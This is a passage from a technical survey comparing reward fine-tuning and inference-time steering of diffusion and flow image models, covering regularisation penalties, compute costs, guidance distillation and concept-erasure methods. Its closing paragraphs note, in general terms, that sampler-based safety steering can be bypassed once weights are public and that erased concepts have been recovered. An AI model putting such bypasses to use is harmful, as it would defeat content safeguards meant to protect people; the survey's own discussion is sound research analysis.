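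They fine-tuned a text-to-image flow map on HPSv2 and compared it with Adjoint Matching and the policy-gradient method Flow-GRPO, giving each about 48 GPU-hours.

| Method | Function evaluations | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 0.665 | 0.426 |
| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
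| Wasserstein-tilted flow map | 4 | 0.401 | 1.383 | 0.250 |
| Wasserstein-tilted flow map | 50 | 0.398 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

The method reached the peak rewards of Adjoint Matching and Flow-GRPO with 47 and 280 times less training compute, respectively. These figures exclude the compute used to distill the flow map. On ImageNet, it scored 0.319 on HPSv2 with one function evaluation, compared with 0.291 for the Meta Flow Map fine-tuning loss and 0.243 for Adjoint Matching, both with 250 evaluations. Its diversity was also slightly higher than either method's, but well below the base model's (0.482 against 0.790).

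These comparisons change the training algorithm along with the penalty, so they do not show that the Wasserstein objective itself gives better images. The speed comes largely from the flow map's short runs. The image experiments also apply the reward's gradient at the endpoint without passing it back through the flow map, a shortcut that the optimality proof does not cover.

### Penalising changes in the output distribution

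Fine-tuning methods usually implement the KL penalty as a squared difference between the student's velocity and the base velocity. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (October 2026), Passaro, Lee and colleagues object that this penalises changes in the dynamics even when the finished samples have the same distribution. Their method keeps the velocity penalty and adds one that compares the finished samples directly.

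The added penalty depends on the whole output distribution $q$, but training needs a score for each sample. The method uses the penalty's first-order change when $q$ gains a little probability at $x$. For a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy, this amounts to adding a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\|x-x'\|^a - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_1}\|x-y\|^a, \qquad 0<a<2,$$

to the reward. The first term rewards samples that differ from the student's other samples, and the second penalises samples far from the base model's. Nobody has to differentiate through the distances, and the method can compute them on latents without another network. Two other versions compare the means and covariances of image features (Fréchet) or reward visual differences measured by the perceptual model DreamSim.

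In the ideal case, the optimum is still a tilted distribution, with the extra term included in the reward. But that term depends on the optimum itself, so the formula no longer gives the target in advance.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared methods at the first checkpoint that reached a set reward threshold. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance from the base model's images for the same prompt, so lower is better. The baseline was RAM, a KL-regularised method, at the penalty strength that drifted least among those that reached the threshold. The base model's diversity was 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text-rendering prompts.

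| Method | GenEval 0.96: drift | Diversity | Text rendering 0.96: drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM alone | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With maximum mean discrepancy | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet penalty | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim diversity | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Each result is a mean over three training runs, and the additions lengthened each training step by 3% to 9%. The comparison at equal reward is stronger evidence than one after a fixed number of updates would be. But the method restores only part of the lost diversity, and it preserves the base model's biases along with its variety.

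### The case for keeping KL

The KL penalty gives the right answer when the reward is a log likelihood, because the tilted distribution is then the Bayesian posterior. If we read the running example as an inverse problem, the posterior variance is $1/3$. The $W_2$ optimum has a variance of $1/4$ and the flow-map version has a variance of only 0.06, so both would make the measurement look more informative than it is.

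For other rewards, the tilted distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all distributions that reach a target mean reward, as *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves. The paper uses this result to choose the smallest tilting strength that reaches the target for each prompt. In the running example, the Wasserstein-tilted flow map has a mean reward of −0.29. KL tilting reaches the same mean reward at $\lambda = 2.4$ with a variance of 0.17, almost three times that of the flow map.

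KL tilting also keeps samples within what the base model can generate. Mammadov and colleagues argue that transport is most useful when high-reward regions have little probability under the base model. But the base velocity is least reliable there, and the learned reward probably is too.

There is also some theory on how much KL divergence a learned reward can justify. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a generator as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ human comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

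$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2\rho M)\}},$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Increasing $K$ beyond roughly $\log(\rho M)$ cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises it slowly. With $\rho=1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 5.6 million raises the data limit by only 28%. In experiments with language models, the predicted form of scaling fitted the measured gains closely. Ban and colleagues found similarly slow growth for images, where the same increase in data raised their win rate from 53.7% to 64.2%.

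A KL penalty does not make the reward more accurate. In the language-model experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), adding the penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward. Developers therefore need held-out rewards or human ratings to choose the penalty's strength.

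## What each route costs, and moving between them

Steering adds computation to every sample. Fine-tuning needs a training run for each reward, but sampling then takes no more computation than before. Which method uses less computation overall therefore depends on how many samples a developer wants for each reward.

### The break-even point

Let $c_0$ be the cost of an ordinary sample, $c_s$ the cost of a steered one and $C$ the cost of fine-tuning. Generating $n$ samples costs $n c_s$ with steering and $C + n c_0$ with fine-tuning. The two are equal at

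$$n^* = \frac{C}{c_s - c_0} .$$

For example, if a forward pass of the network takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two, an ordinary 50-step sample takes 50 units. Steering with four endpoints per step adds a forward and a backward pass for each endpoint, or $50 \times 4 \times 3 = 600$ units, which brings the total to 650.

Suppose the developer fine-tunes with Adjoint Matching for 1,000 iterations, each with 40 trajectories of 40 steps. Each step takes 7 units of compute: 1 to simulate the student, 3 for a forward and a backward pass through the base model, and 3 for the same two passes through the student when computing the loss. The total is 11.2 million units, so fine-tuning takes less compute than steering after about 18,700 samples.

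The break-even point depends on details of both methods. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compute the loss at only half of the steps, which lowers the training compute to 8.8 million units and the break-even point to about 14,700 samples. Potaptchik and colleagues also count evaluations of the reward network when steering. Their formula gives 850 units per steered sample and a break-even point of 14,000 samples. A developer who trains five students to compare five strengths needs five training runs and breaks even at about 93,000 samples.

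Some rewards are used for far fewer images than these numbers. In an inverse problem, the measurement is part of the reward, so every damaged photograph has its own reward. The user wants only a few reconstructions, so steering takes much less compute than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is better for a general preference reward that applies to millions of images, and it also keeps the wait for each image short.

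Steering methods vary widely in how much compute they need. Potaptchik and colleagues count the following evaluations, including those of the reward network, for $K$ steps and $N$ endpoints per step. The example uses $K=50$ and $N=4$.

| Sampler | Evaluations per sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | $K$ | 50 |
| DPS | $4K$ | 200 |
| Best-of-$N$ | $(K+1)N$ | 204 |
| Steering, gradient-free formula | $K + 2NK$ | 450 |
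| Steering, gradient-based formula | $K + 4NK$ | 850 |
| Search among $M=4$ candidates per step | $2MNK$ | 1,600 |

Steering at only some of the steps reduces computation. Holderrieth and colleagues apply Weighted Diamond Maps at 10 of 25 steps, with two model evaluations per endpoint. With 64 endpoints, this takes 1,305 evaluations, not counting backward passes or the reward network, and gives a GenEval score of 0.785. Best-of-64 takes 1,600 evaluations and scores 0.748.

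*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, also covers methods that need no reward model at inference, such as optimising the prompt or adjusting the network's attention. These methods add little computation but give less control over the result.

### Paying once for all rewards

A stochastic flow map has a training cost of its own, which the developer pays once for all rewards. If the map costs $M$ and the developer has $m$ rewards, the break-even point for each reward becomes

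$$n^* = \frac{C - M/m}{c_s - c_0} .$$

Potaptchik and colleagues trained their ImageNet Meta Flow Map for 100,000 iterations on batches of 360 examples, or 36 million examples in total. That is about 3.5% of the roughly one billion used to train the original flow model. Each example took at least three units, so training the map took at least 108 million units, equal to about ten of the fine-tuning runs in the illustrative example.

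With those compute requirements, a developer with fewer than ten rewards would do better to fine-tune, however few samples each reward needs. With 20 rewards, steering would take less compute up to about 9,700 samples per reward. DPS and Weighted Diamond Maps avoid training a new network by using ones that already exist.

### Published times and memory

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned on two 80 GB A100 GPUs. One iteration of Adjoint Matching, with 40 trajectories, took 156 seconds, compared with 152 for the discrete adjoint method and 204 for the continuous one. A thousand iterations of Adjoint Matching would take 43 hours, or 87 GPU-hours. The efficient version by Shin and colleagues cut the total by a factor of four in their own tests. The same saving would lower the illustrative break-even point to about 4,700 samples.

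Holderrieth and colleagues report that steering with Weighted Diamond Maps raised the time per image from 0.2 to 10 seconds on SANA-Sprint, a text-to-image model with 0.6 billion parameters that needs very few steps, and from 11 to 483 seconds on a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev. At those rates, 87 GPU-hours of training takes as long as the extra computation for steering about 32,000 images on SANA-Sprint, but only 660 on the FLUX flow map. These figures give only an order of magnitude, because the models and possibly the hardware differ, and fine-tuning a model as large as FLUX would take longer than 87 GPU-hours.

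Fine-tuning needs a lot of memory, but only on the developer's machines. Gradient steering needs extra memory wherever the model runs, and DPS on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needs more than most personal computers have. Selection methods need less memory than gradient steering because they avoid the backward pass and can run their samples one after another.

A fine-tuned model gains little from extra sampling steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained with 40 steps and found no statistically significant improvement when sampling with 100 or 200, apart from slightly more diversity. Scores fell with 10 steps. A user who wants to use more compute to get a better image therefore has to add steering or selection.

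### Direct comparisons

The cleanest comparison of the two routes is a test by Potaptchik and colleagues on a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture, where the exact target is available. They drew 4,096 samples with each method and compared them with exact samples using the sliced Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar samples are within each set and between the two sets. Lower is better for both.

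| Method | Sliced Wasserstein | Maximum mean discrepancy | Network and reward evaluations per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.49 | 0.76 | 1,000 |
| Steering, gradient-free, 128 endpoints | 0.29 | 0.0064 | 257,000 |
| Steering, gradient-based, 128 endpoints | 0.51 | 0.027 | 513,000 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.20 | 0.017 | 1,000 |

The last column follows from their 1,000 sampling steps and the formulas above. Fine-tuning beats gradient-based steering on both metrics but gradient-free steering on only one. With one value per method and no error bars, the test can't establish which route is more accurate. But it does show that a student can come about as close to the target as steering with many endpoints, using a small fraction of the compute during sampling. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the student, and a two-dimensional problem is much easier to learn than images.

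On ImageNet, the same researchers steered towards a single class but fine-tuned across all classes, so the results are not comparable. The Feynman–Kac experiments compared a steered model with a fine-tuned one three times its size. Holderrieth and colleagues' comparison on SANA-Sprint is closer to a fair test. It lists HyperNoise, by Eyring and co-workers, which trains a network once to adjust the starting noise towards higher reward, next to methods that repeat their work for each image.

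| Method on SANA-Sprint | Seconds per image | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| HyperNoise | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Weighted Diamond Maps | 10 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-$N$ | 15 | 0.79 |
| Optimising the starting noise for each image | 30 | 0.81 |

The trained method achieves more than a third of the improvement of Weighted Diamond Maps and adds a hundredth as much time. But the table omits the compute used to train it, and all the results except those for the base model and Weighted Diamond Maps come from an earlier paper. GenEval measures only how well the images match their prompts, so the table does not show which method stays closer to the tilted distribution. A fair test would give both routes the same base model, reward and total compute for a fixed number of samples, and measure diversity as well as reward.

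### What each route guarantees

All the guarantees below concern the tilted distribution and assume an exact base model.

| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steering with a stochastic flow map | Samples converge to the target as steps and endpoints per step increase | Perfect map, bounded reward and reward gradient, noise level between two positive constants |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Samples converge to the target as the population grows, even with poor value estimates | Correct weights; the population needed can grow exponentially with dimension |
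| DPS and one-endpoint steering | None at a fixed strength | Nearly correct when the reward is weak |
| Adjoint Matching | The optimal control is the only critical point | Memoryless noise, smooth drift and reward, a student that can represent any function |
| Meta Flow Map fine-tuning loss | The exact velocity is the only fixed point, even with one endpoint per state | Perfect map, training states that cover the whole space, a sufficiently flexible student |
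| Implicit Tilt Matching | The fixed point of each stage is the exact velocity for the next strength | Exact model from the previous stage, a sufficiently flexible student |

For steering and Sequential Monte Carlo, the theory describes the samples a user gets, and the user can reduce the error by using more compute. The fine-tuning results describe the model that training would produce if it succeeded. They don't bound a student's error after a given number of iterations, and once training stops, a user cannot reduce that error by taking more sampling steps.

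Practical implementations also depart from the conditions. Under the exact memoryless schedule, the noise almost vanishes near $t=1$, which holds the student close to the base velocity there. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that slightly more noise made fine-tuning substantially faster, so with step length $h$ they used

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-t+h)}{t+h}} .$$

They also capped large terms in the loss. A capped term contributes no gradient, and only about a quarter of the terms from the first ten steps stayed below the cap. The ImageNet steering experiments rescaled every correction. The theorems therefore explain why the methods should work, but their guarantees don't extend to the image models these methods produced.

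### Steering with a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning normally fixes the strength. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, make it adjustable again during sampling. Their method runs the base model and the fine-tuned model at the same noisy state and combines the two velocities:

$$b_t(x) + w\,\big(\hat b_t(x) - b_t(x)\big) .$$

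A scale of $w=0$ gives the base model, $w=1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. If the fine-tuned model is exact, the difference between the two models' velocities is $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla V_t$. The two models together therefore store an estimate of the value gradient. Using it takes two network evaluations per step, with no reward model or backward pass.

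Jin and colleagues argue that the scale $w$ has the same effect as changing the strength from $\lambda$ to $w\lambda$. Combining the scores this way gives the score of a density proportional to $p_1^{1-w}(p^*)^w$, and so to $p_1 e^{w\lambda r}$. This is correct at $t=1$, but at earlier times the exact correction for strength $w\lambda$ is the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{w\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x]$, which in general is not $w$ times $\nabla V_t$.

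In the running example at the midpoint with $x=0$, doubling the strength should raise the correction from 2 to 2.67, but setting $w=2$ raises it to 4. If we follow the combined velocity to the end, we get a Gaussian with variance $3^{-w}$.

| Scale $w$ | Guided samples: mean, variance | Exact tilt at $\lambda = w$: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.33, 0.33 | 1.33, 0.33 |
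| 1.4 | 1.64, 0.21 | 1.47, 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.96, 0.11 | 1.60, 0.20 |

Extrapolation overshoots the new target and removes too much variety, while interpolation does not go far enough. Jin and colleagues found a close match in a one-dimensional test with a mixture of two Gaussians and a linear reward. That test is close to the best case, because for a single Gaussian with a linear reward, the value gradient is proportional to $\lambda$ and the rescaling is exact. They acknowledge that this kind of sampling does not guarantee the intended distribution, that the argument holds only for a fully converged student trained with a KL penalty, and that some popular fine-tuning algorithms have a different optimum.

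The method still works well as a control. The results below are for versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers fine-tuned for each task with a policy-gradient method.

| Measure | Base, $w=0$ | Fine-tuned, $w=1$ | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 64.4% | 93.2% | 94.4% ($w=1.4$) |
| PickScore, preference task | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.58 ($w=2.2$) |
| ImageReward, preference task | 0.99 | 1.40 | 1.39 ($w=2.2$) |
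| Text accuracy, text-rendering task | 0.543 | 0.886 | 0.930 ($w=2.8$) |
| Aesthetic score, text-rendering task | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.00 ($w=2.8$) |

Most of each gain comes from the original fine-tuning. Extrapolation adds a little, but in the text-rendering task it lowers aesthetic quality somewhat. Interpolation lets a user choose a different compromise. At $w=0.4$, the text model keeps about 70% of the gain from fine-tuning, with an accuracy of 0.785 and an aesthetic score of 5.28.

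Raising the scale too far can undo most of the gain. For one model trained to make images that compress poorly, the measured ratio rose from 1.35 at $w=1$ to 1.43 at $w=1.6$, then fell to 1.37 at $w=3$. These experiments did not measure diversity, but the running example suggests it would fall quickly under extrapolation.

### Storing guidance in the weights

Conversion in the other direction is already common for prompts. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, combines the predictions of one network with and without a prompt $c$:

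$$b_t(x) + w\,\big(b_t(x \mid c) - b_t(x)\big) .$$

This is the same formula as above, with the prompted prediction in place of the fine-tuned model. The corresponding reward is $\log p(c \mid x)$, and $w=1$ gives the ordinary prompted model. Users usually choose a larger $w$ to make images match the prompt more closely. The errors are also the same. If we read the running example as an inverse problem and treat the measurement as the prompt, the table of means and variances describes classifier-free guidance exactly.

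Guidance makes each step take two evaluations. In 2023, Meng and co-workers removed the second one by training a student to reproduce the combined prediction:

$$\Big\| \hat b_t(x; c, w) - \big[\,b_t(x) + w\,(b_t(x\mid c) - b_t(x))\,\big] \Big\|^2 .$$

In guidance distillation, the student takes the scale $w$ as an input, so users can still adjust it within the range used in training. Black Forest Labs used this method for FLUX.1-dev, the starting point of several experiments described earlier. Potaptchik and colleagues also trained their ImageNet maps with built-in guidance. In such cases, the "base model" already favours images that closely match the prompt or class, and the reward tilts that distribution further.

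A developer can distil any steered sampler in this way, including one that follows a reward. The student avoids the extra computation that steering requires for each sample, but it reproduces the sampler's bias, such as the over-concentration of one-endpoint steering, unless the developer trains it with a loss designed to remove that bias.

### Using both routes

A developer can fine-tune for a reward that applies to every image and then steer for whatever a particular user wants. Uehara and colleagues devote a section of their tutorial to combinations of fine-tuning and inference-time methods. If the fine-tuned model samples the tilted distribution for reward $r_1$ at strength $\lambda_1$, exact steering with reward $r_2$ at strength $\lambda_2$ gives

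$$p_1(x)\,e^{\lambda_1 r_1(x) + \lambda_2 r_2(x)} .$$

If fine-tuning and steering use the same reward, their strengths add. A developer who fine-tunes at the intended strength and then steers at that strength too gets twice the intended strength.

Splitting a strong tilt between fine-tuning and steering can make steering more accurate. In the running example, the target at strength $\lambda=2$ has a mean of 1.60 and a variance of 0.20. Steering the original model with one endpoint at $\lambda=2$ gives a mean of 2.56 and a variance of 0.018. If we first fine-tune exactly to $\lambda=1$ and then steer with one endpoint at $\lambda=1$, the mean is 1.69 and the variance is 0.171. Steering then applies a smaller tilt, and the fine-tuned model's endpoint posteriors are narrower, so replacing the posterior with one endpoint introduces less error.

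The endpoints must come from the fine-tuned model's posterior. A stochastic flow map trained on the original model would draw them from the original model's posterior instead, so the developer has to distil a new map. Selection is simpler because it needs only samples from the fine-tuned model, as in the Feynman–Kac runs on the fine-tuned SDXL.

Classifier-free guidance still works after fine-tuning. When Domingo-Enrich and colleagues applied it to a model fine-tuned with Adjoint Matching, a higher guidance scale made the images match their prompts better but reduced diversity, as it does in an ordinary model.

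### Suppressing a concept by either route

Developers also use these corrections to keep a model from generating certain content, such as nudity or the style of a particular artist. Let $s$ be a text description of the unwanted concept. The natural reward is $-\log p(s \mid x)$, which is high for images that do not show the concept. Two well-known methods from 2023 use the corresponding correction, one during sampling and the other to fine-tune the weights.

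Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and co-workers, extends classifier-free guidance with a term that pushes away from the concept:

$$b_t(x) + w\,\Big[\,b_t(x\mid c) - b_t(x) - \mu_t(x)\,\big(b_t(x\mid s) - b_t(x)\big)\Big] .$$

The weight $\mu_t(x)$ is zero for components of the prediction that already differ enough from the concept, so outputs for unrelated prompts change little. Each step takes three model evaluations instead of two. An operator can change the description or the weight for each request without training.

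Erased Stable Diffusion, by Gandikota and co-workers, trains the network to produce the negative guidance itself. A student starts as a copy of the model and regresses its prediction for the concept onto a target from the frozen original:

$$\hat b_t(x \mid s) \;\longrightarrow\; b_t(x) - \eta\,\big(b_t(x\mid s) - b_t(x)\big) .$$

The strength $\eta$ sets how far the student moves away from the concept. The student trains on partly finished images that it generates for the concept, so the method needs no image dataset. After training, sampling takes the same amount of compute as before. For an artist's style, the method changes only the layers that take the prompt as input. For content that can appear without being named, such as nudity, it changes other layers.

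Both methods extrapolate as classifier-free guidance does, so neither samples the exact tilted distribution for its reward. Pushing away from the concept can also affect related images that the developer wanted to keep.

### Adjusting, undoing and releasing a change

| | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the strength | Immediate, for each sample | Requires another run, or the base model and a guidance scale |
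| Changing the reward | Immediate, unless the method trains a network for each reward | Requires another run |
| Undoing the change | Run the ordinary sampler | Return to a saved copy of the base model |
| After release of the weights | Lasts only if users run the modified sampler | Remains the default behaviour |

Steering is easier to adjust and undo than fine-tuning, which helps a developer who is still deciding on a reward. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, users cannot switch off the steering, and it can correct a mistake without retraining. Once the weights are public, anyone can bypass a protection such as Safe Latent Diffusion by running the model with an ordinary sampler.

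Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so users get the modified behaviour by default. This is an advantage for preferences such as better composition, which users have no reason to remove. For safety restrictions, it protects mainly against accidental or casual use. If the original model is also public, a user can run that instead.

Even without the original model, researchers have repeatedly recovered concepts that fine-tuning had supposedly removed, sometimes through unusual inputs and sometimes after a little further training. A model that no longer responds to a concept's name may still be able to generate the concept, because training on a few prompts doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned from its original data.
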